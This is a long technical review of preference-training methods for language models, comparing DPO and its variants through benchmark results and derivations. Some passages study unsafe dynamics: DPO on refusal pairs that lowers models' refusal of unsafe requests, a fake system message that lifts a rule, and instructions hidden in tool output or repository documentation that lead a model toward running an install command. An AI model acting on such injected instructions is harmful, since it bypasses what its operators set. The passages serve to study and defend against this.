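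SimPO's lead over DPO was similar in both years. Yuan and colleagues also found SimPO ahead by 1.7 to 6.4 points in four other settings. But for the fine-tuned Mistral model, DPO scored higher in 2026 than SimPO had in 2024, so the training recipe and the evaluation can evidently matter as much as the choice of loss.

The DPO baseline in Yuan and colleagues' 2026 study may also have been too weak. They tried β = 0.01 and β = 0.1 and kept the setting with the lower validation loss, but losses at different β are not on the same scale. A policy whose margin on a pair exceeds the reference's by 10 has a loss of 0.31 at β = 0.1 and 0.64 at β = 0.01. Choosing by loss therefore tends to favour 0.1, while Liu and colleagues found that Mistral did best at 0.01.

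Yang and colleagues found almost no difference between DPO and SimPO. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO scored 25.1 and SimPO 25.9. ORPO scored well below both, at 17.3, which agrees with the earlier finding that DPO overtakes it after tuning. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 28.9 and SimPO 30.0, with 90% confidence intervals of about two points either way.

Absolute scores from different studies are not comparable. Before any preference training, the same Llama model scored 26.0 on AlpacaEval 2 in the tests by Meng and colleagues and 13.5 in those by Yang and colleagues.

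### Ignoring the reference where it disagrees with the label

Hybrid-DPO, the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, keeps the reference but replaces its margin with zero whenever that margin is negative:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\max\{0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}\})\big)$$

This is ordinary DPO on a pair where the reference agrees with the label, but on a pessimistic pair the training signal no longer fades before the policy ranks the pair correctly. The change is larger when β is larger. A pair with a reference margin of −47 starts with a weight of 0.99 at β = 0.1 and 0.62 at β = 0.01, compared with 0.5 under DPO.

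The French and English prompt illustrates the drawback. Suppose again that β is 0.5, that labellers choose one post 62% of the time, and that the data include the minority's labels. The table gives the probability of the right post when each loss is minimised. For simplicity, the last column uses the DPO loss without the reference margin, and leaves out length normalisation and the target margin.

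| Reference's probability for the right post | Majority of labels | DPO | Hybrid-DPO | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | right | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | right | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | wrong | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | wrong | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

Hybrid-DPO gets the first case right but fails in the last, where the reference was right and most labellers were wrong, because a negative reference margin shows only that the reference and the label disagree, not which is right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify noise when labels are often wrong.

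They prefer this rule to a better reference because their preference-trained reference, a Llama 3 8B model trained with SimPO, was still pessimistic on about 45% of pairs. That figure is based on total log-probabilities, while SimPO trains on average log-probabilities per token, so the model may rank some of these pairs correctly when scored by the average.

The cleanest test changed only the reference margin. Two copies of the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B were trained, one with Hybrid-DPO and one with DPO, using the same data, reference, learning rate and β = 0.01. Hybrid-DPO scored 28.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 24.3. A judge preferred Hybrid-DPO's answers 55.9% of the time, more than three standard errors above an even split. The Hybrid-DPO policy also ranked 60.4% of validation pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for the DPO policy. This is good evidence that the change helped at that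 setting. However, the change also raises the weight of nearly half the pairs, so DPO might also have improved somewhat with a higher learning rate.

The paper's main claim is a larger gain, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO. That figure is based on the following scores, with DPO first and Hybrid-DPO second.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
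|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 22.6 → 32.8 | 18.5 → 29.6 | 7.9 → 13.9 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 35.1 → 38.9 | 31.4 → 47.9 | 15.4 → 25.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 24.3 → 34.7 | 21.9 → 33.6 | 23.0 → 33.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.9 → 49.5 | 41.3 → 46.2 | 31.5 → 35.2 |

The 41.2% is the mean of the twelve relative gains. Low baselines inflate it, since the six-point rise from 7.9 to 13.9 counts as a 76% gain. On the length-controlled scores alone, the gains are 3.8 to 10.4 points and the mean relative gain is 30%.

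The version in this table also uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference and adds a further margin of 10 that the policy must reach on every pair. On the fine-tuned Llama model, the clipped margin alone accounts for 4.5 of the 10.4 points. SimPO scored 30.7 there, more than the clipped margin by itself, so Hybrid-DPO beat SimPO only with the two additions.

The full method beat SimPO by 0.5 to 5.5 points across the four models. Pan and colleagues used ordinary DPO with a SimPO-trained reference and beat SimPO by about as much on other models. Yuan and colleagues did not compare against that method, so it is hard to tell how much clipping adds once the reference is better.

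### Constrained preference optimisation

Yang and colleagues' constrained preference optimisation (CPO) keeps the reference policy on every pair and adds a reward for ranking the labelled responses correctly. Contrastive preference optimisation, an older reference-free method, is also abbreviated CPO.

They start from the RLHF objective and add γ times the average policy margin on the labelled pairs. Strictly, this objective has no maximum. A policy can make the added term as large as it likes by pushing the rejected response's probability toward zero, while the KL penalty stays finite. The loss used for training avoids this problem by calculating the extra margin from the reference:

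$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})-\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right)$$

When γ = 0, the formula reduces to DPO. The formula cannot use the probabilities of whole responses, because they are too small. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, and its reciprocal would be far larger than every other term. The experiments presumably used a rescaled probability, such as an average per token.

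The paper proves that if γ is large enough, the optimal policy ranks every pair in the dataset correctly. With β = 0.5 and a reward gap of 0.5, the threshold for γ is about 0.054 on the prompt where the reference gives the English post a probability of 0.1. But no policy can rank every pair correctly if the data contain the same pair with opposite labels. If 38% of the recorded labels favour the French post, the loss at that γ is lowest when the English post has a probability of only 0.31. If the labels are unanimous, DPO also ranks the pair correctly with enough training, so the extra margin mainly speeds this up.

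Constrained preference optimisation had small advantages over DPO and SimPO on one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2 it scored 26.6, which is 1.5 points above DPO and 0.7 above SimPO. On Arena-Hard it scored 32.6, compared with 28.9 for DPO and 30.0 for SimPO, but its confidence interval overlaps SimPO's. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, it met the strict standard 35.1% of the time, compared with 34.0% for DPO and 33.8% for SimPO.

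A test with deliberately bad references produced much larger differences. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They used the resulting model as both the starting point and the reference, and trained on the remaining pairs. The share of pessimistic pairs rose to between 53% and 60%. DPO then scored 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0, while constrained preference optimisation scored 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3.

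This is the best evidence that an extra margin helps when the reference is poor. It does not show that the method is unaffected by a poor reference, because the method scored 34.0 with the ordinary reference and the same judge. The test also used clean labels, so disagreeing with the reference was nearly always right.

Yang and colleagues also derive a second version with a strict constraint on each pair, which they have not yet tested. Its loss turns out to be the same as a smoothed form of Hybrid-DPO. In both, the target is a soft maximum of the reference margin and a fixed threshold:

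$$\frac{1}{\tau}\log\left(e^{\tau\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}}+e^{\tau\gamma}\right)$$

Here γ is the threshold and τ controls the smoothness. One of their experiments suggests how the strict version might do. They clipped the reference margin at zero, as Hybrid-DPO does, and scored 23.9, while the version with the extra margin scored 34.0. There is no score from the same judge for DPO with the ordinary reference. The nearest substitute is constrained preference optimisation with a small γ of 0.1, which scored 26.5. So clipping may have brought no gain over DPO here, although it beat DPO in the controlled test by Yuan and colleagues.

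### Accuracy and calibration

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how highly a judge model rates the answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured factual accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). Across five pairs of models, the chat version made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base version.

The comparison of training methods used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which was trained for one pass over 3,000 preference pairs and then asked 22,267 factual questions. A confident error is a wrong answer whose tokens have an average probability of at least 0.95. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bands. The table also includes a separate set of DPO runs at other values of β.

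| Training | Accuracy | Confident errors | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 1,615 | 0.357 |
| SimPO | 45.4% | 1,687 | 0.390 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 47.1% | 1,641 | 0.378 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 46.8% | 1,701 | 0.389 |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 47.4% | 1,595 | 0.370 |
| DPO with a capped margin, β = 0.1 | 47.7% | 1,580 | 0.361 |

SimPO lost 2.4 points of accuracy and DPO lost 0.7. Huang and colleagues conclude that the reference has a stabilising effect. DPO's accuracy stayed above SimPO's at every β, which supports this conclusion, but the calibration figures do not clearly support it. At β = 0.05, DPO was calibrated about as badly as SimPO and made slightly more confident errors, so a weak pull towards the reference did no better on calibration than having no reference.

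The comparison also used only one SimPO setting. Its learning rate was apparently 5 × 10⁻⁶, 5 to 10 times the values that Yuan and colleagues tried. A small learning rate is one of the few things that keep a SimPO policy near its starting point, so this setting may have put SimPO at an unusual disadvantage.

A reference did not prevent similar damage over a longer run. When Huang and colleagues continued DPO on Mistral 7B, accuracy fell from 47.6% after one pass to 43.8% after eight. Their capped version of DPO stops increasing β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) for a pair once it reaches a ceiling. The ceiling is lower when the reference's predictions for the start of its answer are more uncertain. With this version, accuracy was still 47.6% after eight passes. However, a policy that hardly changes would also keep its accuracy, and these tests did not measure whether the answers improved in other ways.

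### Where the gains come from

Removing the reference policy does not seem to explain why SimPO works. Mistral scored worse when Liu and colleagues removed only the reference margin from DPO. SimPO also has length normalisation and a target margin, and a model trained without the normalisation wrote worse answers.

The tests by Yuan and colleagues allow a rough comparison between SimPO, which drops the reference, and methods that keep one. Averaged over the four models, SimPO scored 35.6 on AlpacaEval 2. RainbowPO, which uses length normalisation but mixes the usual reference with a fixed target margin, scored 35.3. TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training, scored 35.0, and plain DPO scored 30.7. Dropping the reference entirely made little difference once the loss had length normalisation and a target margin.

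Three very different changes to DPO each gained about five points. This could be because each fixed a different weakness, or because the DPO baseline was poorly tuned. A cleaner test of the reference's effect would run the same length-normalised loss with and without a reference and tune both equally carefully. The likelihood term looks like a weaker substitute, since ORPO trailed DPO in the direct comparisons and adding the term to DPO gained less than two points.

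None of these benchmarks tests conflicting or adversarial prompts. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard contain general requests, IFEval contains instructions that can all be followed, and the remaining questions are factual. Afanasyev and Iov describe their evaluation as covering "adversarial prompting", but they used Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, a set of ordinary conversations.

The omission matters because the methods should behave differently on these prompts. Suppose the starting model refuses to follow a fake system message that lifts the French rule, and a careless labeller marks the compliant answer as better. DPO still gives the refusal some weight. SimPO gives it none, and Hybrid-DPO discards it because it conflicts with the label.

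## Experiments with contradictory or near-identical preference pairs

The reference policy matters most when labels contradict one another. Suppose a share *p* of many labellers choose response $y_1$ over $y_2$. By the margin identity, the optimal policy's odds between the two are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

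The reference supplies the starting odds, and the labels multiply them by the last factor, which the table gives for several splits.

| Split of labels | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 55–45 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 60–40 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 58 |
| 70–30 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 4,800 |
| 90–10 | 9 | 81 | 3.5 billion |

If labellers split evenly over the French and English posts, the trained policy keeps exactly the reference's odds at every β. If the reference writes in French nine times out of ten, so will the trained policy. If 70% of labellers choose the English post and β is 0.1, training from the same reference multiplies the odds of English by about 4,800, and the policy then writes in English 99.8% of the time.

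This calculation assumes enough labels to measure the split. A hundred labels from an evenly divided population will often split 55–45, which changes the odds sevenfold at β = 0.1. With one label per pair, as in most preference datasets, the calculation is only a rough guide.

### Majority and minority opinions

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, trained two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia 2.8B, on opinions about global issues on which people disagree. They took survey questions and answers from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, and had GPT-3.5 write a response for each answer. The preferred responses expressed each opinion as often as people in that country held it, while the rejected responses expressed opinions picked at random.

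During DPO training, Yao and colleagues tracked β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) on held-out pairs. It rose when the preferred response expressed the most common opinion, but stayed negative and kept falling when the preferred response expressed the least common one. They attribute this to opposite labels cancelling out, but the labels cancel completely only at an even split. Minimizing the DPO loss also requires a negative value on minority pairs. With a 70–30 split, the optimum is +0.85 for pairs that favour the majority's response and −0.85 for the same pairs with the labels reversed.

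The change in the opinions themselves is a clearer sign of failure. Yao and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far the model's distribution of opinions was from the survey's. For Pythia on the American data, the distance rose from 0.122 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.352 after DPO. DPO increased the distance for both models in all three countries.

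For example, one of their questions asked about the European Union's response to climate change. 56% of people called it a somewhat good job and 24% a somewhat bad one, a 70–30 split between those two answers. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the reference policy roughly those odds, and at β = 0.1 the DPO optimum would then multiply them by a further 4,800. Hu and colleagues predict this kind of damage on prompts that the reference policy already handles well.

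Their alternative, group distributional preference optimisation, has the model state an opinion before writing its response. One part of the loss matches the stated opinions to the survey percentages. The other applies DPO to pairs that share a stated opinion, so their labels no longer contradict each other. The distance for Pythia on the American data fell to 0.068, and β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) rose on both majority and minority pairs. When Yao and colleagues tested the parts separately, the DPO part alone did not correct the distribution. The improvement came mostly from training directly on the survey percentages, which requires knowing the target distribution.

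### What one policy can represent

A split in preferences also doesn't show how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three groups of equal size and summaries of three lengths. The table shows the reward each group assigns to each length.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
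| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The average reward is lowest for medium summaries. But if each group follows the Bradley-Terry model, a random labeller prefers a medium summary to a long one 50.3% of the time, because groups B and C mildly favour the medium summary and group A, which strongly objects, casts only a third of the votes. At β = 0.1, DPO would raise the odds of a medium summary over a long one by about 14%, while a policy that maximised the average reward would cut them by a factor of 28.

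In general, with unlimited data, the higher a response's Borda count, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the reference policy. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random labeller prefers it to another response drawn from the dataset, so the result depends on which alternatives the developer included. Shirali and colleagues measured this effect using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

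Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy should maximise the average reward across groups, and prove that no method can learn from anonymous labels how responses rank by average reward. This goal is open to objection because the Bradley-Terry model treats very consistent choices as strong preferences, but people can also choose consistently about things that hardly matter to them. The researchers accept that how to weigh people's interests is a social question as well as a technical one.

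If a member of every group labels each pair, DPO can recover the groups' average reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that all groups choose $y_1$, given that they agree, are the exponential of the sum of their reward gaps. A loss that uses only unanimous pairs can therefore estimate this sum and divide it by the number of groups. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any loss of this kind that finds the right policy must discard every pair on which the groups disagree.

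They tested this loss on Llama 3 8B with three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the average reward on test pairs rose from 67.4% with ordinary DPO to 71.7% with this loss. Unanimous labels were unusually easy to obtain because the simulation redrew each group's choice until all three agreed. A separate reward model trained on ordinary anonymous labels reached 89.6%, so the learning method mattered more here than how disagreement was handled.

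### Training for a second objective

Contradictions can also arise between stages of training, when a developer trains for one objective and then another. If the second stage uses the first stage's model as its reference, and both stages reach their optimum, the final margin on a pair is

$$\Delta_2=\Delta_{\mathrm{base}}+\frac{g_1+g_2}{\beta}$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the reward gaps under the two objectives. A second objective that exactly reverses the first has $g_2=-g_1$, so it returns the policy to the base model. If the two responses are equally good by the second objective, $g_2$ is zero and the first lesson survives. Had the developer kept the base model as the reference for both stages, $g_1$ would drop out of the formula, and the second optimum would retain nothing from the first stage.

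Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in this way, using the first stage's model as the reference for the second. They trained only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model, with β = 0.3. They compared all margins with the base model's. The table shows the percentage of the first objective's test pairs on which the policy's margin was higher than the base model's, so 50% means no overall change.

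| Data | First objective, then second | After first stage | After second stage | Gradient angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic comparisons | Harmless, then helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% | 90.2° |
| Anthropic comparisons | Helpful, then harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% | 90.4° |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbose, then coherent | 86.1% | 80.1% | 90.0° |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherent, then verbose | 66.0% | 57.0% | 90.1° |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% | 90.1° |
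| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% | 88.4° |
| UltraFeedback | Follows instructions, then honest | 85.1% | 87.8% | 89.7° |
| UltraFeedback | Honest, then follows instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% | 90.1° |

None of these second objectives exactly reverses the first. Bhandari and colleagues found no pairs with flipped labels, and fewer than 1% of the prompts in the two Anthropic sets overlapped. The formula's prediction for an exact reversal therefore remains untested. The Anthropic objectives come closest, since training on harmlessness alone lowered the helpfulness figure to 38.1%, and training on helpfulness alone lowered the harmlessness figure to 41.1%.

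When the objectives differed without contradicting each other, the policy forgot only part of the first one or none of it. The policy retained the harmlessness objective from PKU-SafeRLHF, probably because many of that dataset's pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer. The two UltraFeedback objectives reinforced each other. Each ordering had only one training run, so smaller differences between rows may be due to chance.

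Individual pairs also changed in both directions, which the averages don't show. After the switch from helpfulness to harmlessness on the Anthropic data, the policy's own margin, averaged per token, rose on 39% of the helpfulness pairs and fell on most others. The largest drops were in the quarter of pairs that the model had previously ranked most confidently.

The last column of the table shows the angle between the gradients for the two objectives during the second stage. Directly opposed gradients would have an angle of 180°, so Bhandari and colleagues conclude that opposition is probably not the main cause of forgetting. The measurement may be too insensitive to support this. Honesty training nearly doubled the margin for following instructions, from 8.2 to 15.1, at an angle of 89.7°, so a large loss can also occur at an angle this close to 90°. Noise in gradients from small batches also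 brings measured angles closer to 90°.

### When the preferred response scores worse on another criterion

Labels can be consistent with one another and still conflict with something else the developer wants. In *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, Liu and Yan (2026) define a conflict pair as one in which the preferred response scores worse than the rejected one on a separate criterion, such as correctness, safety or brevity. All other pairs are matching pairs. Training on conflict pairs tends to make the policy worse on that criterion, and training on matching pairs tends to reverse the decline. They call the net decline "constraint drift".

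Their diagnosis before training compares the two effects:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{total cost saved by the preferred response on matching pairs}}{\text{total extra cost of the preferred response on conflict pairs}}$$

Cost here measures how badly a response does on the criterion. If ρ is below 1, the preferred responses have a higher average cost than the rejected ones, and Liu and Yan predict drift. They also use ρ as an estimate of the most weight the conflict pairs can keep without causing drift. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with conflict pairs at several weights and estimated the weight at which drift changed sign.

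| Dataset | Criterion | Conflict pairs | ρ | Weight at which drift was zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Length | 57% | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K | Correct answer | 71% | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| ARC | Correct answer | 58% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Math-Calc | Correct answer | 56% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| TL;DR | Length | 58% | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety | 2.5% | at least 1 | no harmful drift |

The diagnosis correctly predicted whether each dataset would cause drift, but the test was fairly easy. Five datasets had a clear majority of conflict pairs and the sixth had almost none, so none was borderline. For four of the five datasets that needed correction, ρ overestimated the safe weight.

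The correction, Conflict-aware DPO, gives conflict pairs an average weight of ρ, with the most severe conflicts receiving the least. It also adds an offset to the loss:

$$-w\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\lambda\,\Delta c)\big)$$

Here *w* is the pair's assigned weight, Δ*c* is the preferred response's cost minus the rejected one's, and λ grows during training if the estimated cost keeps rising. The offset has the same effect as scaling the reference policy's probability of each response in proportion to exp(−λ*c*), which makes costly responses less probable. By the margin identity, this lowers the optimal margin on a conflict pair by λΔ*c*.

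Liu and Yan report lower drift than plain DPO on all four datasets in their main comparison. But they give two sets of figures for plain DPO, one from that comparison and one from the experiment with different weights. The table shows drift in characters for HelpSteer2 and in the probability of a wrong answer for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Plain DPO, main comparison | Plain DPO, weight experiment | Conflict-aware DPO |
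|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 59 | 20 | 18.7 |
| GSM8K | 0.129 | 0.059 | 0.082 |
| ARC | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.046 |
| Math-Calc | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.066 |

Compared with the lower set of baselines, the correction would have increased drift on three of the four datasets, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. In the main comparison, the corrected policy also gave the preferred responses more probability relative to the rejected ones than plain DPO did (0.640 against 0.566 on HelpSteer2). But in the weight experiment, giving conflict pairs less weight slightly lowered this figure, so the runs may have differed in some other way.

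Most of the reported reduction in drift on HelpSteer2 came from the weights, which lowered it from 59 to 20 characters. The offset, which amounts to changing the reference, lowered it only slightly further, to 18.7. The offset contributed most on GSM8K, where drift fell from 0.105 to 0.082.

Drift here describes only how the policy divides probability between the two responses in each pair, so it could improve while the policy's answers stayed the same or got worse. When a judge model compared the corrected policy's answers with plain DPO's on HelpSteer2 prompts, it rated 75.5% of the comparisons as ties. The corrected policy won 14.1% and lost 10.5%.

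### Two refusals that are nearly the same

The probability of responses outside a preference pair can matter more than how probability is split between the two responses in it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it answer "Yes". This is a harmful form of likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response loses probability to responses that mean the opposite.

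The cause is how a language model scores the next token. The model represents the text so far as a vector (a list of numbers) and multiplies it with a vector for each possible token. Training on this pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". This subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors have in common.

In a simplified case with two features, denial and emphasis, "No" has the values (1, 0), "Never" (1.5, 1) and "Yes" (−1, 0). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves it in the direction (−0.5, −1), which reduces emphasis but also denial, because "Never" is the stronger denial. Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 80% for "No", 15% for "Never" and 5% for "Yes". After two steps of this size, the probabilities are 68%, 1% and 31%. After four, "Yes" has reached 77%. The loss falls throughout because the probability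 of "No" keeps rising relative to that of "Never".

Razin and colleagues saw this in real models trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" shifted probability to "Maybe", "No" and "Never". In other cases the probability went to harmless variants, such as the same word with a space before it.

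DPO on pairs of similar responses can also make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. When one response refused and the other complied, they marked the refusal as better, so no pair favored compliance over refusal. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drops were similar on test prompts.

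The reference model in these runs usually refused, but it gave little protection against a shift towards compliance. As in Song and colleagues' counterexample, the DPO loss stays the same if the probabilities of both labelled responses fall by the same factor, even when the lost probability moves to compliant responses. For a single pair, changing the reference or β alters the size of the training step but not its direction.

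Randomly breaking ties between similar responses gave similar results. This does not contradict the calculation for a 50–50 split, where the optimal policy stays at the reference. Each pair received only one random label, so no opposite label on the same pair cancelled its effect.

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of these vectors over the preferred and rejected responses. The score is

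$$H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. They tested the prediction by training on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The groups' order by score matched their order by displacement for every model, while a simple count of textual differences did not predict displacement.

When the refusal data was filtered to the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a term to the loss for the likelihood of the preferred response also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did. Filtering worked when it kept up to 15% of the data, but refusal rates fell again when it kept more. A developer would therefore have to discard most of the pairs. The experiment also did not test whether models trained on the filtered data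 refused harmless requests too.

### Why training can become unstable

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe three related problems with DPO. The rejected response's probability falls very quickly, training increasingly suppresses the rejected response instead of improving the preferred one, and probability spreads to responses outside the data. They trace all three to the ratio between the loss's derivatives with respect to the two probabilities:

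$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}=-\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}$$

If the preferred response has a probability of 0.3 and the rejected one 0.003, the derivative for the rejected response is 100 times as large. The reference policy scales both derivatives by the same factor, so changing it would not change this ratio.

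However, the imbalance depends on which variable the derivatives are taken with respect to. With respect to log-probabilities, the two derivatives are equal and opposite. Yan and colleagues argue that reward models avoid the problem because their derivatives are balanced, but they calculate those derivatives with respect to rewards. DPO's derivatives are also balanced when taken with respect to its implied reward, which is a log-probability ratio. The formula therefore cannot by itself explain why DPO would be less stable than training a reward model.

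A later paper, *Rethinking DPO* (2025), also identifies the rejected response as the cause, arguing that the logarithm's curvature amplifies its effect. Lowering a probability from 0.02 to 0.01 changes its logarithm by 0.69, while raising one from 0.30 to 0.31 changes it by only 0.03. This is another way of describing the same imbalance. The paper also reports measurements of probability shifting toward responses outside the data.

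Yan and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of instability than the formula. In a small network with four prompts and ten responses, the preferred responses gained probability early in training and later lost it, while responses outside the data gained it. The problem was milder when the starting model already gave both labelled responses a fairly high probability.

They then trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems, using either each model's own answers or outside ones. The outside answers were the dataset's solutions for the preferred response and another model's attempts for the rejected one. The table shows the share of test answers to which GPT-4 gave full marks.

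| Preferred response | Rejected response | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | No preference training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Own answer | Own answer | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Outside answer | Own answer | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Own answer | Outside answer | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Outside answer | Outside answer | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Pairs of the model's own answers did best for both model sizes, but the advantage is clear only for the smaller model. For the larger one, pairs made entirely of outside answers came within a point.

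Yan and colleagues also tried separate values of β for the two responses, to slow the fall in the rejected response's probability. With β = 0.1 for the preferred response, poem writing stopped improving once β for the rejected response went below about 0.08. They suggest that a very small β for the rejected response makes DPO behave like supervised training on the preferred responses.

Razin and colleagues also took both responses in every pair from the model itself, but this did not protect their refusal training. The results probably differ because the researchers chose their pairs differently. Yan and colleagues removed problems on which the model's answers were all good or all bad, so the remaining pairs contrasted a better solution with a worse one. Most pairs in the refusal data contrasted one refusal with another.

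## Training experiments on prompts with conflicting instructions

When a rule sets which of two conflicting instructions has priority, the response that follows the higher-priority instruction is always labeled as preferred over the one that follows the other. DPO has no finite optimum on pairs with unanimous labels, so here the reference policy mainly affects how quickly the training signal fades.

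A developer still needs the two responses. Chen and colleagues produce both by running code. Other researchers combine answers from public datasets with responses from larger models.

In *Diagnose, Localize, Align* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the model being trained writes two responses to a conflicting prompt. A judge model scores how well each response keeps to the role and limits in the system message, and the higher-scoring response is treated as preferred. If both responses break the system message, the model learns from the pair only to break it less badly. The loss is DPO with a separate weight for each token, and the default reference is the frozen base model. In a system of several cooperating models, the method raised accuracy on medical questions by 5.6 points. Accuracy measures success at the task, so this gain is only indirect evidence of better compliance with the instruction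 hierarchy.

### Conflicts between two goals

Chen and colleagues distinguish a task's goal, which is what the model should accomplish, from its constraints, which limit how the model does it. In the French and English prompt, both messages are compatible with the same goal, a blog post, and only their constraints conflict. If a system message forbids revealing a password and the user asks for it, a constraint conflicts with a goal. Two goals conflict when the two messages set different tasks and the model can do only one. Chen and colleagues found no conflicts between goals in two existing training sets, OpenAI's IH-Challenge and NVIDIA's HieraSuite, so they built some.

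In an example from Chen and colleagues, the system message tells the model to put the user message inside XML tags, while the user message tells it to swap upper and lower case throughout the system message. The preferred response is the user message inside tags, and the rejected one is the system message with its case swapped. A language model wrote 99 text-processing instructions of this kind, each with a Python function that carries it out, and a second model checked them. Chen and colleagues paired every instruction with every other in both orders, which gave 9,702 prompts. They then removed those with empty or identical outputs, which left 9,544 preference pairs.

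Every pair has a counterpart in which the two operations swap roles, so a model that always added tags would be right on one prompt and wrong on the other. However, the instruction to follow always mentions "the user message" and the instruction to ignore always mentions "the system message", so a model could still score well by matching those words without learning anything about priority. The important evidence therefore comes from tests on other kinds of task.

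Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B-it for one pass over the data, about 150 updates. They used DPO with β = 0.1 and the starting model as a fixed reference, and varied neither. They then tested the models on four benchmarks, which include contradictory rules, competing tasks, attempts to get around safeguards, and instructions hidden in the output of tools. Their measure is

$$\text{conflict resistance rate}=\frac{\text{score with the conflict}}{\text{score on the same task without it}}$$

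A model that scores 80% without the conflict and 60% with it has a rate of 75% (60/80). Dividing the scores separates difficulty with conflicts from difficulty with the task itself. But the rate can also rise because the model gets worse at the conflict-free version.

The average rate rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Gemma, with gains in all ten test categories. In one case, the untrained Qwen model tried to run an installation command it found in a code repository's documentation. After training, it summarised the repository and asked before installing anything. Matching the words "user message" is very unlikely to explain that change.

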